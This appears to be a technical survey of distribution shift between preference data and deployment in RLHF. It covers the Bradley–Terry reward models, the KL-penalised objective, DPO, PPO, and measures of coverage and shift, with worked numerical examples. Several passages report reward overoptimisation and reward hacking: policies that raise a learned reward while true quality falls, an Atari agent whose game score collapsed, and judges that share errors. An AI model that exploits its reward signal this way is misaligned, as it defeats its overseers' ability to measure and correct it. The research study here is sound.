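# Distribution shift between preference data and deployment in RLHF, and how to plan human feedback

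## What a preference dataset records and how deployment can differ from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. In RLHF, people compare answers instead of writing them, because picking the better of two answers is easier than composing a good one. These comparisons form a preference dataset, which records certain raters' opinions of certain models' answers to certain prompts at one time. The trained model then serves other people with other requests. A difference like this between training data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift.

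### One preference pair, from rater to deployment

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries judged responses from 21 language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

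A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The pair alone doesn't record why the rater preferred that response. The reason could have been accuracy, caution or length, and GPT-4's answer is more accurate, more cautious and longer. The label also doesn't mean the chosen response is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that it was only preferred to the alternative shown, and both can be wrong. The label also depends on when the rater gave it. A rater comparing the same two texts in 2017, when Zuma held office, would have had good reason to choose the other one.

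Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a pipeline that much later work follows. Their starting model, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, wrote four responses to each prompt (two is now usual), and a hired rater picked the best. They used these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. They then trained the language model to write responses that score highly. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model before preference training is called the *reference policy*. After training, the developer deploys the policy, and the raters' choices affect its responses only through its weights.

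### From labels to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It ties the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ to the difference between their rewards $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of $\sigma(1)=1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means making the observed labels as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when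 it is lower by 1.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The formula also cannot separate noise from disagreement. Every rater might pick the first response 73% of the time, or 73% of raters might always pick it and the other 27% never do. With one label from each rater, both populations yield the same fitted difference of 1. In the second case, if the deployed model mostly serves people like the 27%, the reward ranks the two responses in the wrong order for most users.

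### How far training may move the policy

The usual training objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$\rho$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, so concern about distribution shift influenced the objective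 from early on.

The penalty slows the movement, but it doesn't make it small. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives one kind of answer and gives another once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores the rare kind one point higher. At the optimum, the rare kind is about twice as common as the usual one. But 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy would most likely contain no example of it, so the reward model would have scored it higher without any rater having judged one. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it still makes the rare kind more common.

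The early large RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as their reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, the current policy writes responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. It then makes the higher-scoring responses more probable, limiting how far one update can go. Human labels influence this process only through the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled responses in their PPO runs. For their writing-style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the reward model, or one comparison for every 400 responses it scored.

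Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula for $\pi^*$ around, so that a response's reward becomes $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, and what remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

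$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains without sampling new responses. Its loss depends only on responses already in the dataset, so any change in the probability of other responses is a side effect. The derivation assumes that the reference policy generated the response pairs. When public pairs came from a model they could not obtain, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference policy, to reduce the mismatch.

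Best-of-$N$ sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes $N$ responses to the user's prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score. A larger $N$ makes a good response more likely, but Liu and colleagues warn that it also makes it more likely that a response will get a high score by mistake.

### Who wrote the responses, and when people judged them

Two pairs of terms cause much confusion in this literature. Responses are *on-policy* if the current policy generated them, and *off-policy* if another model or an earlier version of the policy did. Training is *online* if labels arrive while it is running, and *offline* if they are all collected beforehand, which gives the developer a fixed dataset. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two distinctions related but not identical.

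The same RLHF procedure can be called "offline" or "online", depending on whether the label describes the preference data or the responses the policy trains on. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls the RLHF behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, "offline" because annotators ranked the responses before policy training. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the original RLHF "online" because the policy trains on its own samples. Lambert also notes a looser sense of "on-policy" that includes data from the current family of models. A system can sample throughout training and still be off-policy. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), for example, Huang, Zhang and colleagues study training on responses from a version of the policy up to 128 steps old.

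| Procedure | Who writes the responses used in training | When people label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Other models | Before training |
| DPO on pairs from the reference policy | The policy's starting version | Before training |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | The current policy | Before training |
| PPO with repeated labelling | The current policy | Before and during training |
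| Online AI feedback | The current policy | Never; a model labels during training |

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes the method in the last row, in which an AI annotator compares fresh pairs in every iteration. In the third row, every score comes from a model fitted to old labels, though people can mistake this for learning from live feedback. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that the "online" algorithms in its own comparison relied on a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that the offline ones used. However many fresh responses an old reward model scores, the scores add no information about what people want beyond the original labels. Fresh sampling can still produce a better policy, and it generally did in that paper's experiments, but only by making better use of existing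 human judgements.

Cost explains why the third row is so common. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, describes RLHF as naturally an online problem, with a person judging every response, that developers turn into an offline one because they can't afford that many judgments. Ziegler and colleagues tried the fourth row, sending new responses to raters throughout a run and retraining the reward model 19 times. Raters preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to those of the fixed-dataset version 71% of the time, but the writing-style tasks showed no benefit. The experiments used GPT-2 in 2019, so these figures are dated.

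### Three kinds of shift

A developer might train an assistant on short chat questions and then deploy it on long coding tasks, where the user provides a folder of source files and a failing test and wants a working patch. Three distributions generate any preference dataset: one over prompts, one over pairs of responses given the prompt, and one over labels given the prompt and the pair. The probability of a record is the product of these three, so if the dataset differs from the comparisons that deployment would yield, at least one of the three must differ.

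*Response shift* is the difference between the responses in the dataset and those the policy now writes. For example, if raters tended to prefer the longer of two chat answers, training lengthens the answers until even a simple question gets six sections with headings, and raters never compared answers of that kind. Because training itself causes this shift, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates differences that arise through ordinary policy optimisation from changes in the environment. The reward model then predicts preferences less well on the optimised policy's distribution than on its training distribution, a difference that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward-model generalisation gap. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal this gap, because those pairs also come from the old distribution.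 Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. If this continues far enough, it leads to overoptimisation, where the reward-model score rises while true quality falls. How exposed a dataset is depends on its coverage, which is how well the distribution behind the data represents the target policy's responses.

*Prompt shift* is the difference between the prompts in the training data and those in deployment. The chat questions were a sentence or two long, while a coding request may be thousands of lines long. The KL penalty offers little protection because it is averaged over training prompts. A policy can stay within a few nats of its reference on chat questions even if it has moved by any amount on source code.

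*Judgement shift* occurs when people's preference between the same two responses changes. For example, a chat rater may prefer a patch with a friendly explanation, while an engineer reading the same two responses in an editor may prefer the bare patch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the factors that affect human judgements. Raters' preferences can also differ from the developer's from the start of a project. When choosing among four summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired raters 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

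Small changes in raters' judgement can have large effects on the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in raters' state affects the reward model, through the Bradley–Terry fit, and then the policy. Suppose that tired raters choose the shorter of two equally good answers 60% of the time instead of 50%. The fitted reward difference rises from 0 to $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and with $\beta=0.1$ the ideal policy's odds of giving the shorter answer rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. According to the paper, the real change depends on model capacity and the optimisation procedure.

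The move from chat to coding brings all three shifts at once, which makes a drop in quality hard to diagnose. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models across public datasets where prompts, response sources and labelling rules all changed together, so it could not attribute the drop in accuracy to any one of them. Each shift needs a different remedy. Labelling fresh responses to the old chat questions addresses only response shift. Prompt shift calls for coding prompts, and judgement shift calls for new labels from people who resemble the users, possibly on pairs the developer already has. Theoretical work tends to isolate response shift. For example, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines offline and online RLHF with the same prompt distribution and the same judge, and varies only the source of the responses. In long tasks,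 prompt shift and response shift are also harder to separate, because the policy's earlier edits become part of its next prompt.

### The problem as researchers put it in 2018

This worry predates RLHF on large language models. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that when people's comparisons came only from the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long volleys. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a research programme to address such failures. It called for a reward model that is accurate off-policy, in situations the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent towards good behaviour it hasn't tried and away from bad behaviour before it occurs. The paper said it was unclear how to do this in a principled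 way. It also reproduced an Atari experiment in which researchers trained a new agent against a frozen, fully trained reward model, and the reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed.

They also asked whether the necessary feedback would be affordable, and suggested that the agent's uncertainty could help decide when to consult a person. They did not address whose preferences to follow or how to combine those of different users, so the paper hardly covers judgement shift across people.

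For the developer of the coding assistant, the problem comes down to four questions:

1. How far do the prompts, responses and judgements in deployment lie from those in the chat dataset?
2. How can the developer detect a shift from the data that a running system yields?
3. When is the fixed dataset good enough to train on without new labels?
4. If it isn't, which comparisons should people label, and when?

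The fourth involves money and delay. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as six weeks of weekly batches, says a smaller contract costs around $500,000, and notes that vendors need weeks of notice for coding work. Theory is of limited help so far. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes the mismatch between reward-model data and the policy's own responses in its error bound. It concludes that labels closer to those responses should reduce the mismatch, but derives no rule for how many labels to buy.

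## Measures of the gap between a dataset and the model's current responses

The developer of the coding assistant can measure response shift first, because most ways of measuring it need no new human labels. Suppose a user asks how to undo the last Git commit, and there are only three possible answers. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the dataset's responses and $\pi$ the current policy.

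| Answer | Dataset $\mu$ | Policy $\pi$ | Ratio $\pi/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Command and one sentence | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Guide with headings | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 |

Training has made the policy more likely to produce the guide, which raters rarely saw. Some measures show this change more clearly than others. Like the KL penalty, they cover only the prompts the developer runs them on, so the developer needs separate tests for a change in the prompts.

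### Log-likelihood of the dataset's responses

The measure that takes the least compute is the average log-probability that the policy assigns to responses already in the dataset. It needs no sampling and no second model. In the example, it is $0.5\ln 0.1+0.45\ln 0.3+0.05\ln 0.6$, or −1.72. If the policy started out identical to $\mu$, the average started at −0.86 and has since fallen by 0.86 nats.

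Such a fall is hard to interpret. Another policy, which gives the second answer 96% of the time and each of the others 2%, has an average of −2.17. That looks worse, but the second answer makes up 45% of the dataset, and raters have judged it many times.

The same ambiguity arises in DPO, where the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses often fall together during training. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that this is natural when the dataset holds only mediocre responses and the model generalises from them to better ones. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) warn in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that the lost probability moves to responses outside the dataset and can make long training runs unstable. Log-likelihood can't distinguish these cases, because it is measured only on the dataset's responses.

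*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) proves that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response outside the dataset's support. This can't hold exactly for a real language model, because probabilities sum to one. When all the dataset's responses become less likely, others must become more likely.

### KL divergence, in total and per token

In the example, the policy's KL divergence from the dataset distribution is

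$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)=0.1\ln 0.2+0.3\ln 0.67+0.6\ln 12\approx 1.21\text{ nats}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ requires samples from the policy and both models' probabilities for them. Reversing the order gives $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$, which is 0.86 here and equals the fall in log-likelihood. As Song and colleagues note, it needs only samples from the dataset, but it gives little weight to the guide because the guide is rare in the dataset.

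Training software usually logs the KL divergence from the reference policy, which can differ from the KL divergence from the dataset. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish between the learned model's distance from the data and the initial model's. If the assistant's starting model wrote guides 60% of the time and the dataset came from some other model, the logged KL would begin at zero while the KL from the dataset was already 1.21. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, say that preference data generally do not come from the policy's starting model, so a penalty on distance from that model doesn't address this mismatch.

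Papers report KL either for the whole response or per token, and the two figures can look very different. The total is the sum of the per-token terms, so 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens comes to 10 nats. At that total, a typical response is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under $\mu$. The total also rises with response length, even if the per-token figure stays the same. The per-token average dilutes local changes. *RAPID* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for small models, found that probability differences between the sampling model and the trained one almost always occurred at single tokens or short runs of them.

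Averaging over responses can also hide a gap. Song and colleagues calculate that with a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$, a response that the policy gives with probability $p$ can be up to $e^{\varepsilon/p}$ times as likely under the policy as in the dataset. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $p=0.01$, this ratio can reach 22,000 while the other 99% of the policy's responses have ratios close to 1. A KL of 0.1 would look small on a dashboard, but one user in a hundred would get an answer that appears about once in 2.2 million dataset responses, so the reward model's score for it would be unreliable. In a constructed three-option problem, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that a single unlucky label on a poorly covered option can lead DPO to a bad policy, even though the best policy has a bounded KL divergence from the initial model.

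### Density ratios and effective sample size

The density ratio $w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ can also be used to estimate the loss on the policy's current responses. This method, called importance weighting, multiplies each dataset response's loss by its ratio and averages the results. The ratios average 1 over the dataset distribution for any policy, but the estimate can depend on a few labels when the ratios vary widely. In the example, a few labels determine the estimate because each guide has a weight of 12 and each bare command has a weight of 0.2.

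The effective sample size turns that spread into a number of responses. For $n$ weighted responses it is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

and for a large dataset the fraction $n_{\mathrm{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$. Here $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ is $0.10^2/0.50+0.30^2/0.45+0.60^2/0.05=7.42$, so the fraction is about 0.135, and 1,000 labelled responses carry the weight of about 135. Huang and colleagues explain that a weighted estimate's variance shrinks as if the batch held only the effective number of samples.

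This calculation is for single responses, but people label pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' ratios. If $\mu$ produced the two responses independently, the expected squared weight becomes $7.42^2$, about 55. The fraction falls to 0.018, so 1,000 labelled pairs count as about 18.

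The effective sample size can also understate the gap, because the developer computes it only from responses in the dataset. A sample of 1,000 dataset responses would almost certainly lack the answer from the earlier example, which the policy gives 1% of the time and the dataset almost never includes. Every weight would then be near 0.99 and the effective sample size near 1,000, even though the true fraction is below 0.5%. The average of the raw weights is a partial check, since it should be close to 1. If the policy put 60% of its probability on answers missing from the dataset, the developer would notice that the average had fallen to about 0.4, but would mistake a drop to 0.99 for noise.

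### Why the ratios fail on long text

The effective fraction can't exceed $e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)}$, because $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ equals the average of $w$ over the policy's responses, and that average is at least the exponential of the average of $\ln w$. For the Git example, the limit is 0.30 and the actual fraction is 0.135. For the 500-token responses at 10 nats, the limit is 1 in 22,000, so a dataset of 22,000 responses has an effective size of at most one. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same exponential decay when a policy trains on its own older responses.

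Measured ratios can give a lower effective fraction than a normal distribution of log ratios predicts. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the ratios between a model in training and the older copy that generated its samples. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the effective fraction fell below one half when the average log ratio reached −0.15 nats per token. A normal distribution would have given about 74% at that point, but the actual log ratios aren't normally distributed because the change is concentrated on few tokens. These fractions are for individual tokens, and the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios.

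Practical methods therefore weaken the weights. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises every ratio to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, choosing the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the effective fraction above a target. In the Git example, $\alpha=0.5$ raises the fraction from 0.135 to 0.58. The drawback is that the weighted data now represent a compromise between the dataset and the current policy, in which the guide has a share of 23% instead of the current policy's 60%.

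Ackermann and colleagues went much further in their language-model experiments, using an exponent of 0.001, which turns a ratio of 22,000 into 1.01 and leaves little of the correction their theory calls for. Their method still beat standard PPO on summarisation, but they had also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy. In a single-seed comparison, with a larger reward model as the judge, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%, and adding two raised it to 71.7%. The experiment is weak evidence that full density ratios work on long responses, because it didn't use them.

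### Coverage as a largest ratio and as a spread of features

In its strictest form, coverage is the largest density ratio over all prompts and responses:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

If $C$ is small, no response is much more likely under the policy than under the dataset distribution. In the example $C$ is 12, or 144 for a pair of guides. Many theorems about fixed datasets use $C$ because bounding it limits how far errors can grow between $\mu$ and $\pi$. A developer can't compute it for a language model, because the maximum is over every possible text and the largest ratio in any sample is only a lower bound. Song and colleagues also use a version that requires one $C$ to work for every policy. For this to hold for all conceivable policies, $\mu$ must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$, which is infeasible for paragraphs of text at any useful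 value of $C$.

The largest ratio also treats every text as unrelated to every other. If raters have judged many short guides, a slightly longer guide is not entirely new to the reward model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, therefore compare features, meaning numbers that describe a response, such as its length or a model's internal representation of it. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of these features among the policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Coverage is then the smallest $C$ for which

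$$V(\pi)\preceq C\,V(\mu).$$

For any weighted combination of features, the policy's responses may vary at most $C$ times as much as the dataset's. This number never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be much smaller.

How well $C$ measures coverage depends on the features. If each of the three Git answers has its own feature, $C$ is 5.1 instead of 12. If the only feature records whether an answer is a command with one sentence, $C$ drops to 0.85, because that feature doesn't distinguish the bare command from the guide. Coverage then appears excellent only because the feature doesn't capture what changed.

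$C$ also doesn't measure a shift in the average. If the dataset's answers run from 100 to 300 words and the policy's from 800 to 1,000, the spreads match and $C$ is about 1. Missing this shift is acceptable if reward is linear in the features, as Kim and colleagues assume, because a slope learned on short answers then holds for long ones. The assumption fails if raters like extra length only up to a point.

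### Disagreement among reward models

A new kind of response does little harm if the reward model scores it correctly. To find responses it may score incorrectly, a developer can train several reward models on the same labels and check where they disagree. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, one useful measure of disagreement is the variance across models of $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. This measure uses differences instead of raw scores because each model can add its own constant to the raw scores.

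*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions. The median variance of their scores for the preferred response ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. Some of that variance came from constant offsets between the models' scores, but the models also differed in the score gaps they gave between responses, though much less on reasoning prompts.

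Eisenstein and colleagues linked disagreement among reward models to shift in the policy's responses. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. On held-out summarisation pairs, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They then ran RLHF, sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps, and checked how similarly the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially under a weak KL penalty. Reward models from different pretraining runs also chose different winners among 16 responses more than half the time on summarisation and chat. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this disagreement because it was nearly the same across reward models.

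Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence than disagreement. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every reward model gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that an error shared by all the judges can leave disagreement low while the risk is high. Without further assumptions about the errors, detecting such an error requires an outside reference, such as fresh human labels.

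A popular way to save memory is to put several scoring heads on one reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) calculates that ten separate reward models built on Google's Gemma 2B would take up roughly 90 GB, and instead puts ten small scoring heads on one model of 9.34 GB. But the heads share everything beneath them. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that reward models with a common pretraining run tend to share overestimates, so heads on a single model are likely to miss more of them than separate models would.

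### Accuracy on newly labelled pairs

A developer needs new judgements to test whether the old labels still predict what people prefer. The developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, asks people to label them, and counts how often the reward model ranks them the same way. Ackermann and colleagues could compute the reward model's accuracy without raters in a toy problem where they knew the true reward. The reward model was accurate on the policy's samples at first but quickly got worse as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

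Agreement between the reward model and new human labels is a noisy measure. If the model agrees with 65% of 400 new labels, the 95% interval extends almost five points either way. Rater disagreement also limits the score, because if raters split 73 to 27 on every pair, no reward model can expect to match more than 73% of individual labels. Accuracy can also drop because the comparisons are harder, since two responses from one policy may resemble each other more than responses from different models do. Having the same raters relabel some old pairs helps to separate a change in the responses from a change in the raters' judgement.

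A public benchmark is no substitute for testing a reward model on the current model's responses, because other models wrote the benchmark's responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, nearly all with answers from a pool of 20 models. Reward models' scores on it tracked best-of-$N$ results well, but using the top scorer for PPO did not ensure a good policy, and PPO results could degrade sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that reward models of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality.

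Accuracy on fresh pairs is closer to what the developer wants to know, but it goes out of date as soon as training resumes. It is also an average, so a reward model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly may still badly overrate one rare kind of answer that the policy will learn to give.

### When nobody knows which model wrote the dataset

Exact KL divergences and density ratios require $\mu(y\mid x)$, the probability of each response under the policy that generated the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues had these probabilities because they generated the data themselves, and they list this requirement as a limitation. Public datasets often mix responses from many models, and probabilities are unavailable for some of them.

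Weighted Preference Optimization, a 2024 variant of DPO, leaves out $\mu$ and weights pairs by their probability under the current policy alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects the shift only if $\mu$ gives every response the same probability, which no language model does.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates $\mu$ instead. It uses the probabilities from a suitable existing model if there is one, and otherwise from a model fine-tuned on the dataset's responses. Errors in these probabilities cause errors in the ratios. If the model gives the guide a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05 and takes the difference equally from the other two answers, the guide's ratio falls from 12 to 6, and the effective fraction appears to be 0.26 when it is really 0.135. A fine-tuned model can also memorise its training responses and overstate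 their probabilities, so it is safer to compute ratios on responses held out from the fine-tuning.

Xu and colleagues reduce their dependence on the ratios with a second model that predicts which response people prefer. To estimate how often people would prefer the new policy's answers, they start from this model's predictions and add a correction based on its errors on labelled pairs, weighted by the density ratios. If the preference model is right, its errors average out to zero, so wrong ratios don't bias the estimate, and if the ratios are right, the correction removes the preference model's bias. Neither guarantee holds when both are wrong, and the method still clips large ratios.

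A rougher check works without knowing the probabilities that the dataset's unknown author assigned to its responses. Matrenok and colleagues generate up to 20 answers to each dataset prompt with the reference policy, score them with a reward model, and find where the dataset's response ranks among them. If the reference policy wrote the dataset, the ranks should be evenly spread. When the data came from a stronger model, the dataset's responses fell in the upper tail, where the reference policy's answers were sparse. They used the ranks for training, but a developer could rank the dataset's responses against the current policy's answers and treat uneven ranks as a warning sign. Evenly spread ranks would not prove that the gap is small, since very different responses, such as a terse command and a long guide, can earn the same score.

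The measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Inputs | Human labels required | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of dataset responses | Dataset; policy's probabilities | None | Falls for harmless and harmful changes alike |
| KL divergence, total or per token | Policy samples; probabilities from policy and dataset's author | None | The average hides rare responses and local changes |
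| Effective sample size | Dataset responses; both sets of probabilities | None | Collapses on long text; misses responses absent from the dataset |
| Largest density ratio | Both sets of probabilities for every possible response | None | Any sample gives only a lower limit |
| Feature-covariance coverage | Responses from both sources; a set of features | None | Ignores changes that the features leave out |
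| Reward-model disagreement | Several reward models; policy samples | None beyond the original dataset | Low when all the models share an error |
| Accuracy on new on-policy pairs | Reward model; pairs from the current policy | New labels at every check | Noisy in small samples; out of date once the policy moves |

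## What proofs say about when a fixed dataset is enough

The developer of the coding assistant already has a fixed dataset, and new labels cost money and take weeks to collect. Theorems can help the developer decide whether to buy more. An upper bound on the error gives conditions under which the old labels suffice, and a lower bound gives an error that no training method can beat with those labels. Nearly all of this work concerns response shift, and its central quantity is coverage.

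### What DPO learns from unlimited labels

Even with unlimited labels, DPO learns only the relative probabilities of responses that occur in the dataset. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and a policy that can represent any distribution. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective under the raters' true reward. For any two responses that the dataset's distribution $\mu$ can produce, the DPO solution satisfies

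$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss does not constrain the probabilities of responses that $\mu$ never produces, so DPO is guaranteed to reach $\pi^*$ only if $\mu$ produces every response that $\pi^*$ does.

Suppose the Git answers in the dataset came from an outside model that never writes guides. The reference policy writes the bare command 49.5% of the time, the command with a sentence 49.5%, and the guide 1%. Raters chose the command with a sentence over the bare command 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is lowest when the policy writes the command with a sentence $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the bare command. Two policies with this ratio can fit the labels equally well even if one writes the command with a sentence 99% of the time and the guide 1%,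 while the other writes the command with a sentence 10% of the time and the guide 90%.

How the model generalises determines which of them training reaches. If the three answers have lengths of 0, 1 and 2, and training can shift their log-probabilities only in proportion to length, then a fitted difference of 1 between the first two implies the same difference between the second and third. The guide's probability then rises from 1% to 99.8%, although no rater has seen a guide. That result is good only if people like guides even more than the second answer.

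Song and colleagues simulated both outcomes. In the first simulation, they described 100 responses by 16 features and trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of those responses. DPO and a method with a separate reward model both made the best response more likely, although it was not in the data. In the second, 500 responses shared no features, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the data gave no information about their rewards.

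### Global and local coverage

A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the condition for unlimited data usually holds in theory. With finite data, the size of the ratios matters. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs a dataset that covers every possible policy. For a method that samples from the policy and penalises KL on those samples, the dataset only has to cover policies near the reference.

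They assume that the reference policy wrote the dataset and that the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on such responses. Let $J$ be the true reward minus the KL penalty. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is the largest density ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over all policies, and $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the largest over policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\!\left(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\!\left(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

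In both bounds, $C$ limits how far errors can grow between the data and the policy.

They also prove that DPO needs global coverage. If the reference policy never produces some response, a policy can fit the reward almost perfectly on the data and still give that response a small probability. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so $J$ is $-\infty$. The proof doesn't show that DPO training would find such a policy.

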